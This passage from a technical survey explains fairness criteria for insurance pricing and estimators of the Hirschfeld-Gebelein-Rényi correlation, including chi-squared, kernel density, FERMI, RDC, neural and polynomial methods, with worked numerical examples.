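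This argument is strong where the outcome is somebody's judgement, as with performance reviews, and weaker for car crashes. Defenders of equal insurance prices can instead appeal to solidarity, the principle that a pool should share losses even when its members' risks differ. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, describe it as keeping cover affordable for people who are at higher risk through no fault of their own. For example, young drivers can't change their age, though they can buy a less powerful car. Under the opposing principle, actuarial fairness, each customer pays their own expected cost, and *Better Together?* (2021) points out that this takes no account of whether people are responsible for their risk.

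The case for requiring independence is less clear for age than for race or gender. Grari and colleagues cite John Macnicol's observation that people are not born into an age group. A person who drives for sixty years pays the young driver's price and later the older driver's price, so age-based prices even out over a lifetime in a way that race-based prices would not.

### Real differences in risk

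The main objection is that parity treats real differences as if they were bias. *FairReweighing* notes that even a perfectly accurate model violates parity whenever outcomes differ between groups, and that parity promotes "laziness". For example, an insurer could price older drivers carefully and give each young driver a quote drawn at random from the older drivers' quotes. The HGR between price and age group would be 0, yet a careful young driver could easily pay more than a reckless one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends the objection to formal fairness criteria in general. In its college admissions example, several popular criteria produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have had by pursuing those aims directly.

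Some loss of accuracy is mathematically unavoidable. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study tariffs that sort customers into price classes, and measure how much the mix of protected groups varies between classes. For finitely many risk levels, they find the smallest variation that still lets everyone pay exactly the price of their own risk. Any stricter limit on variation forces some prices away from risk, and they prove a lower bound on how far. In the example above, exact pricing needs one class that is entirely young and another entirely old.

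The cost can also grow once customers react. If an insurer charged everyone 360 euros, a rival could offer older drivers 310 and still make a profit. If half of the older drivers left, the average cost of the remaining customers would rise to 400 euros, making the rival's offer even more attractive to the other half. Economists call this adverse selection, and *Better Together?* gives it as one reason for charging people their expected cost.

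Supporters of parity can answer parts of this. If the recorded outcomes are biased, losing accuracy against them is partly a gain. If the aim is solidarity, moving money from older to younger drivers is the purpose of the rule. Adverse selection is less of a threat when the rule binds every insurer and customers cannot do without cover. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives the example of Irish private health insurance, where everyone on a plan pays the same whatever their health, but it warns that this depends on an effective scheme for equalising risks across the market. A moderate λ also allows a compromise, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the public accepts some cross-subsidy as long as prices broadly follow risk. None of these answers deals with the random quotes, which satisfy parity but help nobody.

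### Parity among people alike in legitimate factors

Conditional demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S only among people with the same value of some legitimate factor L, such as income for a loan or annual mileage for car insurance. Equalised odds has the same form, with the outcome Y in place of L. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler et al., 2024) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical lender.

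| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity, so the HGR between approval and gender is 0. But at every income level, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan. With equal numbers of men and women overall, the HGR is 0.14 at high income, 0.20 at medium income and 0.14 at low income, so the largest conditional HGR is 0.20. The same gap gives different values because HGR also depends on the mix of men and women at each level. If the lender approved women at the men's rates, conditional parity would hold, but 70% of women and 50% of men would get loans. Satisfying either kind of parity can therefore violate the other.

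The result then depends on which factors count as legitimate, and Ghassemi and colleagues leave that choice to the user. In the household insurance simulation described earlier, floor area drives the cost and varies with the policyholder's age. If floor area is legitimate, prices may vary with age as far as floor area explains it; otherwise, they must be flat across ages.

Zhang and colleagues propose a graded version for insurance. Among customers who share all non-sensitive factors, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest, and premiums must cover the group's expected losses. If the young and older drivers of the example differed only in age, they would pay 600 and 300 euros at α = 0, and 360 euros each at α = 1. At α = 0.8, the most accurate prices would be about 438 and 351 euros. The rule does not limit price differences between customers whose other factors differ, so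 proxies for age can still affect the price, even at α = 1.

Measuring conditional parity is difficult when L is continuous. Ghassemi and colleagues note that any method needs several people at each level of L, so they assume that L is discrete or that the modeller has cut it into bands. Banding brings back the problem that HGR was supposed to avoid for age. Within a band of 10,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, older drivers may still drive less than younger ones, in which case a price that depends only on mileage will appear to depend on age. Narrower bands contain fewer drivers. If all the drivers in a band have different ages and different prices, some function of age matches some function of price perfectly, and the HGR of the raw sample is 1 even if age and price are independent. Taking the largest value over many bands makes this overestimation worse.

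Ghassemi and colleagues use a single penalty that combines the gaps between two groups' predictions at all levels, so they do not need to split the data into separate models. The gap at each level is how far one group's distribution of predictions would have to move to match the other's. They have to decide how much each level counts, for instance equally or in proportion to its size. Because the method compares two groups, it does not cover a continuous attribute such as age.

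### HGR penalties in insurance pricing

Insurers often build a price in two steps. They first reduce the variables describing the car to one risk score and those describing the neighbourhood to another, then feed both scores into a final model. In their 2022 paper, Grari and colleagues argue against applying a fairness penalty only to the final model. If the neighbourhood score already carries information about the protected attribute, the final model can only give the whole score less weight, which also loses legitimate information about risk. They therefore train both scores and the final model together under one HGR penalty. In tests on 100,000 French motor policies with gender as the attribute, joint training was more accurate than the two-step model at every level of fairness.

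They also used the latitude and longitude of the policyholder's home as a two-dimensional continuous attribute, since location can stand in for race. As λ rose, predictions across France moved towards the national average. In one commune, the predicted likelihood of a claim fell from above 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

These penalties act on the pure premium, the estimate of expected cost. Customers pay a commercial price that also includes a margin, and *OptiGrad* (Grari and Detyniecki, 2024) shows that the margin can reintroduce dependence on the attribute. Suppose every driver has a pure premium of 300 euros, so parity holds perfectly. If older drivers are less likely to shop around, an insurer seeking profit might multiply their premium by 1.6 and that of young drivers by 1.2, giving prices of 480 and 360 euros.

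Grari and Detyniecki instead apply the penalty to the final price. Their model chooses each customer's multiplier, between 1.2 and 1.6, to maximise

expected margin + λ₁ · (share of quotes accepted) − λ₂ · HGR(price, S).

The expected margin is price minus pure premium, multiplied by the probability that the customer accepts the quote. Raising λ₂ from 0 to 1,250 cut the HGR between price and age from 0.15 to 0.07, and between price and employment status from 0.14 to 0.06. The trade-off between margin and accepted quotes hardly changed except at the largest λ₂, which suggests that the insurer could remove much of the dependence with little loss of margin or accepted quotes. However, the dependence was weak to begin with, and the 46,129 quotes came from a public data set that its publisher had enlarged with synthetic records.

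## Estimating the coefficient through densities, and the chi-squared penalty

The calculations so far used known probabilities. An insurer has only a list of drivers, each with an age and a quote, and the definition of HGR doesn't work when applied directly to such a list. Suppose a computer drew quotes for three drivers at random, without using their ages.

| Driver | Age | Quote (euros) |
|---|---|---|
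| A | 25 | 410 |
| B | 45 | 380 |
| C | 70 | 450 |

Let g(age) = age, and let f map the quotes 410, 380 and 450 to 25, 45 and 70. Then f(quote) equals age for every driver, and the correlation is 1. The definition allows this f because a function only has to assign one value to each quote. The same construction works for 100,000 drivers, and Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, point out that it needs distinct values in only one of the two variables. Ages in whole years repeat, but quotes calculated to many decimal places rarely do, so the sample HGR of almost any pricing model is 1.

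Witsenhausen's matrix gives the same answer. Each driver has their own row and column, where the joint probability and the row and column totals are all 1/3, so the entry is (1/3) / √(1/3 × 1/3) = 1. Multiplying a vector by this matrix only reorders its entries, so all three singular values are 1. HGR is therefore 1 and χ² is 2, the highest values possible with three categories.

Every estimator must therefore either restrict f and g, for example to functions a neural network can learn, or smooth the data, as Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui do.

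The simplest way to smooth is to sort drivers into ten age bands and ten price bands and count how many fall into each of the 100 cells. With few drivers per cell, however, the counts differ by chance from what independence predicts. For K price bands and L age bands, the estimated χ² of independent variables averages about (K − 1)(L − 1)/N, where N is the number of drivers. For 200 drivers and a ten-by-ten table, that is 81/200, or about 0.4, the same as the χ² of two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.54. The counts also don't work for training by gradient descent. Raising a quote by a cent leaves every count unchanged unless the quote crosses the edge of a band, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the quote.

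### From data points to Witsenhausen's matrix

A kernel density estimate (KDE) replaces the bands with bumps. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each driver's point in the plane of price and age, and adds the bumps together:

p̂(y, s) = (1 / (N h²)) · Σ K((y − yₙ)/h) · K((s − sₙ)/h).

Here K is the standard normal density, the sum covers all N drivers, and both variables are in units of their standard deviations. The bandwidth, h, sets the width of the bumps. The rest of the calculation follows the discrete case:

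1. Lay a grid of M price points by M age points over the plane and compute p̂ at each of the M² points.
2. Divide by the total so that the values sum to 1, and add up the rows and columns to get the probabilities of each price and each age.
3. Form Witsenhausen's matrix Q from these probabilities.
4. Take the second largest singular value of Q as the estimate of HGR, or add up the squared entries and subtract 1 to get χ².

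Every step is smooth, so the computer can trace a change in χ² back to the model's parameters. If the model raises one driver's quote slightly, that driver's bump moves, the densities at nearby grid points change a little, and so does χ².

The three drivers show what smoothing does to the estimate. Use only their own three ages and three quotes as the grid. Instead of a bell-shaped bump, let each driver keep 80% of their weight at their own age and pass 10% to each of the other two ages, and do the same for quotes. All row and column totals are still 1/3, and Q becomes:

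| Q | Quote of A | Quote of B | Quote of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of A | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Age of B | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Age of C | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The singular values are 1, 0.49 and 0.49, so HGR has fallen from 1 to 0.49 and χ² from 2 to 0.48. If each driver kept only 60%, HGR would be 0.16. Only the amount of smoothing differs between the three calculations. Three points are an extreme case, but the bandwidth affects the estimate in any sample.

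### Bandwidth, grid and cost

A very small bandwidth gives each driver a separate spike and brings back the HGR of 1. A very large one merges the bumps until price and age look independent. Mary and colleagues set the bandwidth with Silverman's rule, a standard formula designed for roughly normal data, according to *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019), an early version of the household insurance paper by Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki. For two standardised variables, the rule gives h = N^(−1/6). For a mini-batch of 200 drivers, the bandwidth is 0.41 standard deviations, or about seven years if ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80. For 100,000 drivers, it is about two and a half years.

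Smoothing tends to lower the estimate. Spreading each point into a bump has the same effect as adding independent noise to every price and every age, and such noise cannot increase HGR. For jointly Gaussian variables with correlation r, the noise raises each variance from 1 to 1 + h², so HGR falls from |r| to |r| / (1 + h²). The table shows the effect for r = 0.9, ignoring sampling error.

| | No smoothing | 100,000 drivers | 200 drivers |
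|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth h | 0 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| HGR | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| χ² | 4.26 | 3.47 | 1.44 |

With a mini-batch of 200, smoothing alone would therefore lower the estimated χ² of a strongly dependent model by two thirds. Sampling error raises the estimate, and it matters most when the variables are nearly independent, as they should be late in training. The two errors do not reliably cancel.

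In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) tested several estimators on artificial data for which they knew the best transformations. They made each data set by adding Gaussian noise to a fixed relationship, such as a circle or a sine curve, and drew the noise ten times. Most estimators gave similar results, but the KDE estimator often gave a lower correlation than the known transformations did. The loss from smoothing is a likely reason.

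A blurred estimate also misses patterns narrower than the bandwidth. The odd-and-even tariff, with its HGR of 1, would look almost independent, which is arguably an improvement. But the estimate would also largely miss a surcharge that applies only at age 25, which an insurer might well want to detect. Giuliani's doctoral thesis, *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning Applications*, warns that a model trained against any HGR estimate may learn to shift its dependence into patterns the estimator cannot detect. With a KDE penalty, these would include fine-grained patterns in age.

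Smoothing does not solve the problem of unusual customers either. Suppose a batch of 200 contains a 99-year-old driver with a quote of 3,000 euros, and nobody else in it is over 80 or is quoted more than 1,000. That driver's bump in the estimated density is separate from the others in both age and price. If the grid extends far enough to cover it, the estimated HGR is close to 1 however the other 199 prices vary with age.

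Grid points must be no further apart than the bandwidth, because otherwise many bumps fall between them. With a bandwidth of 0.41, about 13 points cover five standard deviations. With the smaller bandwidth for 100,000 drivers, it takes about 35. Jiang and colleagues report that the number of operations grows in proportion to M²N for the densities and M³ for the singular values. With a 50 by 50 grid and a mini-batch of 200, that is about 500,000 operations for the densities and 125,000 for the singular values. With all 100,000 drivers at once, the densities take 250 million and the singular values still take 125,000. Training repeats these calculations at every step. A second protected attribute, or a location with latitude and longitude, adds another axis to the grid and multiplies the number of operations for the densities by M again.

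Researchers disagree about how transparent the method is. It is deterministic, so two auditors with the same data and settings get the same number. But Giuliani and colleagues object that an auditor must know the grid and the bandwidth to reproduce it, and that these settings influence the result in ways that are hard to interpret. Giuliani and Lombardi add that f and g cannot be plotted. This is true of the χ² penalty, which never computes f and g, but the singular-value version does allow it. Dividing the second pair of singular vectors of Q by the square roots of the price and age probabilities gives f and g at every grid point.

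### What penalising an upper bound does

Mary and colleagues use the singular value to measure dependence and χ² to train against it. In a demographic-parity version of their loss, the model minimises

MSE(Ŷ, Y) + λ · χ²(Ŷ, S),

with χ² computed from the smoothed densities. Since HGR² is at most χ², a small penalty guarantees a small HGR. If the model reaches a χ² of 0.04, HGR is at most 0.2. The guarantee covers the smoothed distribution of the batch, however, and the drivers' true distribution may be more dependent.

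χ² is easier to compute than HGR because it needs no singular values. It is also easier to train against. In the three-driver example the second and third singular values are both 0.49. When two values tie like this, the largest of them has a kink, and the gradient depends on which of the two patterns the computer happens to pick. Even without a tie, a step that weakens the strongest pattern may strengthen the runner-up. A sum of squares has no kink and weakens all patterns at once.

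The disadvantage is that χ² can be much larger than HGR². The early version of the Grari paper raises the concern that the bound is loose when dependence is strong, so the penalty may over-penalize the model. In the Gaussian case, the slope of χ² = r² / (1 − r²) is 1 / (1 − r²)² times the slope of HGR² = r². The two slopes are almost equal at r = 0.1, but at r = 0.9 the slope of χ² is about 28 times larger, so a λ that suits the end of training may be far too high at the start.

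An upper bound is also a poor basis for comparing finished models. Jiang and colleagues warn that a smaller value of the bound does not necessarily mean less bias. Suppose model A has one pattern of dependence, with a χ² of 0.30, and model B has four patterns of strength 0.3 each, with a χ² of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. Model A looks better by χ², but its HGR is 0.55, compared with 0.30 for model B. Neither ranking is wrong, since HGR measures only one of model B's four patterns, but an auditor who reports χ² as if it were HGR would mislead readers.

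### The 2019 experiments

In a paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mary and colleagues first tested the penalty on five data sets with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, repeating an earlier comparison by Donini and colleagues. They measured fairness by the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly predicts a positive outcome for people who have one. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy first and the gap second, in percentage points.

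| Data set | Neural network | Network with χ² penalty | Donini and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 84 / 14 | 83 / 3 | 77 / 1 |
| Drug (drug use) | 79 / 15 | 78 / 0 | 79 / 10 |
| German (credit) | 74 / 47 | 73 / 25 | 73 / 5 |
| Arrhythmia (heart disease) | 74 / 19 | 75 / 15 | 75 / 5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 97 / 1 | 96 / 0 | 96 / 9 |

On the Adult data, the penalty removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by one point. Results were worse on the German and Arrhythmia data, with a remaining gap of 25 ± 14 points on the German data. Mary and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training neural networks on small data sets. The COMPAS row is weak evidence about the penalty, because the network without it already had a gap of only one point.

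These tests could not show whether χ² is a good substitute for HGR, because with two groups χ² equals HGR² and the bound is exact. The crime-rate experiment described earlier, on the Communities and Crime data, was the more relevant test because the attribute was continuous. Mary and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between the joint distribution and independence, and it too worked smoothly with mini-batches. Deep networks lost less accuracy than linear models for the same gain in fairness.

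That experiment tested equalised odds, and its fairness score was the largest HGR over all outcomes. In the plot for deep networks, this score lies roughly between 0.4 and 0.5, so the penalised models were still far from independence by that measure. Part of this score may be estimation error, since conditioning on the crime rate leaves few communities with similar outcomes, and taking a maximum favours the largest error. Demographic parity is easier to estimate because a single density covers the whole batch. The results therefore suggest the penalty can work for demographic parity, but they do not measure how well.

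Later comparisons are mixed. In 2020, Lee and colleagues repeated the continuous set-up using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and compared χ² with Soft-HGR, their penalty on several patterns at once. Soft-HGR did no better than χ² when they scored the models by the largest HGR, but modestly better by mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from the other. They say this shows how sensitive such comparisons are to the choice of fairness measure.

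Lee and colleagues also took a model trained without a penalty and ran five more steps of gradient descent using only ten samples that included the protected attribute. Soft-HGR beat χ² by both measures. A KDE smooths heavily with so few samples. Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.68 standard deviations for ten points, which would shrink a Gaussian correlation by almost a third.

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) tested how well the KDE estimator measures dependence but left it out of their training experiments. Their finding that it underestimates dependence therefore does not show that models trained with the χ² penalty are less fair than others.

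### Discrete attributes and exact singular vectors

When the prediction is one of a few classes and the attribute one of a few groups, no smoothing is necessary. Baharlouei and colleagues estimate Q directly from the classifier's probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a loan applicant repays and a 30% chance that they default. Averaging the probabilities over everyone estimates the overall share of each class, and averaging them within a group estimates the share in that group. The probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, so the gradient exists even though the classes are discrete.

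Their penalty is λ · HGR², the squared second singular value, which they write as a contest:

minimise over the model, maximise over v: prediction loss + λ · ‖Qv‖².

Here v is a vector with one entry per group, of length at most 1 and orthogonal to the vector with entries √P(s). It acts as an adversary, chosen to be the scoring of the groups that the predictions reveal best. Adversaries in fairness research are often neural networks, which may fail to find the best answer, but this one has an exact solution, the second singular vector of Q. Each training step computes that vector and then updates the model's parameters to weaken the corresponding dependence.

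With two groups, the adversary is even simpler. It estimates a person's group from the predicted class, using one number for each class, and training the model maximizes the smallest possible error of this estimate. By the formula for binary variables in the earlier section, a larger minimum error means a smaller HGR.

The exact solution allowed Baharlouei and colleagues to prove that training converges. Under smoothness conditions, the algorithm comes within a tolerance ε of a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the loss. The number of steps is proportional to ε⁻⁴, so halving the tolerance takes up to 16 times as many steps. A stationary point need not be the best solution, and the proof assumes that every step uses the whole data set.

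### Unbiased gradients from small batches

In the ten-by-ten table of independent prices and ages, χ² was 0 for the full population but averaged about 0.4 for mini-batches of 200. Averaging over many batches does not remove this excess, which arises because χ² squares and divides estimated probabilities, and the average of a squared estimate is larger than the square of the average. Gradients computed from such batches are also biased, so the usual guarantee that gradient descent converges does not apply.

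Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, found a way around this for classifiers with discrete attributes. They call χ² exponential Rényi mutual information and their algorithm FERMI. It rests on a piece of school algebra: for a positive number a and any number b,

b²/a = max over w of (2wb − w²a),

and the maximum is at w = b/a. Each term of χ² has this form, with b = P(y, s)/√P(s) and a = P(y). Applying the identity to every combination of class and group gives

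χ² = max over W of Σ [ 2 W(s, y) P(y, s)/√P(s) − W(s, y)² P(y) ] − 1,

where W is a table with one number per combination. The probabilities that depend on the model, P(y, s) and P(y), are no longer squared or divided by one another. A batch's average estimates each of them without bias, so it also estimates the whole sum without bias for any fixed W. The group shares P(s) do not depend on the model, and the computer calculates them once from the full data.

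For each batch, training then alternates between a small step that changes the model to lower the loss and a small step that changes W to raise the sum. Lowy and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate stationary point for any batch size, even one person, in a number of gradient evaluations proportional to ε⁻⁵. The proof of this rate assumes that every class keeps some minimum share of the predictions. Without that condition the algorithm still converges, but more slowly.

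A batch of one person contains only one group, so the χ² computed from it is always 0 and the direct penalty has no effect. FERMI can still learn from that person because W retains information about the other groups from earlier batches.

Lowy and colleagues compared FERMI with other methods on the Adult data, using logistic regression to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, with gender as the protected attribute. Their naive baseline replaced a random share of the predictions with the most common answer. FERMI had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity at every batch size tested, from 1 to 64, and with batches of four it almost matched its full-data results. With batches of one, none of the competing methods, including those of Mary and colleagues and of Baharlouei and colleagues, beat the baseline.

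This does not contradict the smooth training that Mary and colleagues reported, since they used batches of 200 and the bias is roughly inversely proportional to batch size. FERMI also did better on the full data, where batch size played no part. With two groups, all three methods aim at the same quantity there, and Lowy and colleagues attribute FERMI's advantage to how they estimate and optimise it.

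In another test they deleted gender from 90% of the records at random, leaving it for about 3,000 people. FERMI lost a little of its advantage, while the other methods barely beat the naive method. An insurer that knows the protected attribute of only some customers faces a similar problem, although customers who disclose it are rarely a random sample.

FERMI's guarantee does not extend to a continuous price and a continuous age. To use FERMI in a regression, a modeller would have to cut both into bands, with a smooth rule that splits each price between neighbouring bands, since otherwise the gradient disappears. Bands for age would bring back the threshold effects that led Mary and colleagues to use HGR, and narrow bands would contain too few people to meet the minimum-share requirement. The choice is therefore between a KDE penalty that keeps both variables continuous but has biased gradients,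 and a banded penalty that has unbiased gradients but measures only the dependence between bands.

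## Estimating the coefficient by searching for the best transformations

Instead of smoothing the data, the modeller can keep the sample HGR from always being 1 by limiting f and g to a family of functions, such as polynomials up to the fifth degree. A computer then searches that family for the pair with the highest correlation.

In the population, the highest correlation that a limited family of transformations f and g can reach is a lower bound on the coefficient, because the family may leave out the best pair. But the correlation measured on the sample used for the search can be too high, because the search also fits f and g to chance patterns in that sample.

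The size of this excess is easy to work out when f is a weighted sum of h features of the price (the price, its square, its cube and so on) and g is a weighted sum of k features of age. If price and age are independent, the squared correlations of the best pair, the next best pair and so on add up, on average, to

h · k / (n − 1),

where n is the number of drivers. The excess in the ten-by-ten table of the previous section follows almost the same formula, since ten bands amount to nine free features on each side. With five features each and a mini-batch of 200, the total is 25/199, or 0.126. The best pair accounts for at least a fifth of this and at most all of it, so a model whose prices have nothing to do with age would typically show an HGR between 0.16 and 0.35. With 100,000 drivers, it would show less than 0.02.

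Measuring the correlation between the fitted f and g on new drivers removes the excess. The estimators below differ mainly in which family of transformations they search and how they search it.

### Random waves

*The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* (Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf, 2013) introduced the RDC as a fast, general-purpose measure of dependence, well before the work on fairness with continuous attributes. The calculation has three steps.

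1. Replace each age by the share of drivers who are no older, and each quote by the share of quotes that are no higher. These ranks run from 0 to 1.
2. Draw k random frequencies w and random shifts b for each variable, and compute sin(w·u + b) and cos(w·u + b) for every rank u. A low frequency gives a gentle curve across the age range, and a high one gives a wave that rises and falls several times.
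3. Find the weighted sum of the price waves and the weighted sum of the age waves that correlate most strongly with each other.

The third step is a standard technique called canonical correlation analysis. Let C_pp be the matrix of covariances among the price waves, C_aa the matrix for the age waves, and C_pa and C_ap the covariances between the two sets. The squared RDC is the largest eigenvalue of

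C_pp⁻¹ C_pa C_aa⁻¹ C_ap,

which a computer finds directly, without trial and error. With k = 10, the setting Lopez-Paz and colleagues used, there are ten sines and ten cosines on each side, so every matrix is 20 by 20 however many drivers there are.

Ranks depend only on order, so RDC is the same for quotes and for their logarithms. In a batch of 200, the 99-year-old driver quoted 3,000 euros has a scaled rank of 1 for both age and price, only 0.005 above the next driver's, so one unusual customer can no longer push the estimate close to 1.

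In theory, choosing the frequencies at random loses little accuracy as long as the computer optimises the weights. Lopez-Paz and colleagues bound the gap between RDC and the best correlation within the family by a quantity of order 1/√n + 1/√k. Halving the 1/√k term, which comes from the random frequencies, therefore takes four times as many of them. The bound does not cover dependence that the family cannot express.

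RDC is much faster than kernel canonical correlation analysis, an older method to which it would be equivalent with infinitely many waves and no ranking step. In the paper's tests on 1,000 data points, the older method took 166 seconds and RDC took 0.005 seconds. On 100,000 points, RDC took 0.4 seconds.

They also tested how reliably each measure could tell dependent data from independent data, using eight patterns, 500 samples of 500 points each and increasing noise. RDC did well on circles and mixtures of waves. It did worse on a straight line, where its flexibility led it to fit noise, and on a step, which smooth waves reproduce poorly. Insurance prices have such a step if, for example, customers under 25 pay a surcharge.

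Twenty features per side are a lot for a small sample. If all of them were truly different, the formula above would give squared correlations that sum to 400/199, or about 2, for 200 independent drivers. The twenty squared correlations would then average 0.10, so the largest correlation would typically exceed 0.3. The real excess is smaller because slow waves resemble one another between 0 and 1.

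Giuliani and Lombardi consider RDC less expressive than their own method because they say it uses a single wave. This criticism fails because f and g are weighted sums of all the waves in the original definition. A more serious limitation is that RDC gives no useful gradient, since ranks stay the same when a quote changes slightly. Researchers therefore use RDC to measure dependence, not as a training penalty.

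### Two small neural networks

RDC fixes its features in advance and optimises only their weights. In their 2020 paper on regression, Grari and colleagues let the computer learn the features too. One small neural network serves as f and turns each price into a number, and another serves as g and does the same for ages. The search repeats five steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch of b drivers, and feed their prices to f and their ages to g.
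2. Compute the mean m and the variance σ² of each network's outputs over the batch.
3. Standardise each output by subtracting m and dividing by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Average the products of the two standardised outputs. This average, J, is the correlation in the batch.
5. Change the parameters of both networks by a small step in the direction that raises J.

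The search ends when J stops rising, and the final J is the estimate of HGR. Step 5 is gradient ascent, which works like the gradient descent that trains the price model but maximizes instead of minimizing.

The third step enforces the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that the definition of HGR requires, but it complicates the fifth step. Changing the network's parameters affects J through the mean and variance as well as through the outputs. Grari and colleagues include both effects in the gradient to ensure convergence and avoid oscillations. A batch of four drivers shows what would happen if the gradient left out the effect through the mean and variance.

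| Driver | Quote | Age | Output of f | Standardised | Output of g | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 25 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 300 | 45 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 500 | 65 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1.41 |

Here J is (1.41 + 0 + 0 + 1.41)/4, or 0.71. With only two quotes, any f that gives the higher quote the higher value has the same standardised outputs, so no adjustment to f can raise J. But if the computer treated m and σ as fixed numbers, the gradient for each output of f would be the standardised output of g divided by b·σ. That is −0.35 for driver 1, 0.35 for driver 4 and zero for the other two. Every step would move the network's values for 300 and 500 euros further apart, but J would stay the same because standardisation cancels the change.

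Write f̂ and ĝ for the standardised outputs. The full gradient for driver i's output is

(ĝᵢ − J · f̂ᵢ) / (b · σ),

which gives −0.18, 0.18, −0.18 and 0.18. The two drivers quoted 300 euros now cancel out, as do the two quoted 500, and f stays where it is.

By the same formula, the search can end when the average of ĝ among drivers with each price equals J · f̂, because the gradients then cancel at every price. This is the best pair's equation from the alternating procedure described earlier, with J in place of HGR. Weaker patterns satisfy it too, so a search can slow down near one of them before it finds the strongest.

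To test the estimator, Grari and colleagues drew 500 values of U evenly between −10 and 10 and set V = F(U) + noise, with four different patterns F. For each pattern, U and V had a Pearson correlation of 0 and, without noise, an HGR of 1. Each network had three layers of ten units. Without noise, the networks recovered an HGR of 1 even for the two hardest patterns, which were discontinuous or highly erratic, while the KDE estimator and RDC fell short on both. As the noise increased, the neural estimate stayed the highest of the three by a growing margin. Grari and colleagues concluded that it was closest to the truth and most robust to noise.

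The noise-free result is convincing because the right answer is known to be 1 and no estimate can exceed it. The conclusion about noise is weaker. Grari and colleagues argue that their estimator can't overshoot because the networks form a restricted set of functions, but this only keeps the estimate from exceeding the sample's unrestricted HGR, which is 1 for almost any continuous data. The estimate can therefore still exceed the true value. The two networks together have around 500 adjustable parameters, as many as there are data points, and if they were fitting the noise, we would expect their estimator's lead over the others to widen as noise increases, as it does here.

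Giuliani's 2025 thesis, *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning*, tested this by fitting the networks to artificial data with known best transformations, then applying the fitted f and g to nine new data sets drawn from the same pattern. On the original data, the networks sometimes gave a higher correlation than the best transformations, a sign of overfitting that was clearest on a circle. On the new data, they did about as well as much simpler methods, except on the pattern y = sin(x²), where they still did better but by a smaller margin.

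Grari and colleagues also report that their estimator usually distinguished dependent from independent samples better than competing estimators did. This result is harder to attribute to overfitting, which also raises the estimate for independent samples.

In a follow-up paper, *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020) prove that the estimator is strongly consistent, meaning that for any tolerance, there is a choice of networks and a sample size beyond which the estimate stays within that tolerance of the true HGR. The proof relies on large enough networks being able to approximate the best f and g, and on the sample correlation converging to the population correlation for fixed networks. It doesn't establish how many drivers are enough, and it applies to the highest correlation the networks can reach, which gradient ascent may not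 find.

The follow-up also shows an advantage of learning f and g as explicit functions. In one artificial data set, a feature varied with the sine of the protected attribute, and a plot of the learned g showed a sine curve. An auditor could plot g in the same way to see which ages a model treats alike. The networks can also take several inputs at once, such as latitude and longitude, without the extra grid axis that a KDE would need.

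The neural version is still used as a benchmark. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares its own method against an HGR penalty computed with a neural estimator.

### Polynomials of a chosen degree

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) object to the neural estimator on two grounds: it overfits, and it gives a different answer each time it runs. Their alternative uses polynomials:

f(y) = α₁y + α₂y² + … + α_h y^h and g(s) = β₁s + β₂s² + … + β_k s^k.

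The modeller chooses the degrees h and k, and the computer finds the coefficients with the highest correlation. They call this estimator HGR-KB.

To find the coefficients, they turn the correlation into a least-squares problem. Take standardised transformations f̂ and ĝ with correlation ρ, and multiply f̂ by a number r. The average squared gap between r·f̂ and ĝ is

r² − 2rρ + 1,

which is smallest at r = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². The pair with the highest correlation is therefore the pair with the smallest gap. Absorbing r into the coefficients of f leaves the problem

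minimise the average of (f(Ŷ) − g(S))², subject to Var(g(S)) = 1,

where f(Ŷ) and g(S) both have mean 0. At the optimum, the standard deviation of f(Ŷ) is the estimate of HGR.

The example of points spread evenly over a disc, where HGR is 1/3, is a good check. With both degrees set to 2, the solution is g(S) = 4S² − 1 and f(Ŷ) = (1 − 4Ŷ²)/3. The standard deviation of f(Ŷ) is 1/3, which matches the HGR.

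Giuliani and Lombardi solve the problem with a general-purpose optimiser that runs for up to 1,000 iterations. The matrix calculation from RDC would also work, because the problem is canonical correlation analysis with powers in place of random waves. With both methods, high powers can cause numerical errors because the values become very large. The fifth power of 80, for example, is more than three billion. Successive powers of age are also highly correlated, so the software drops powers that are nearly linear combinations of the others.

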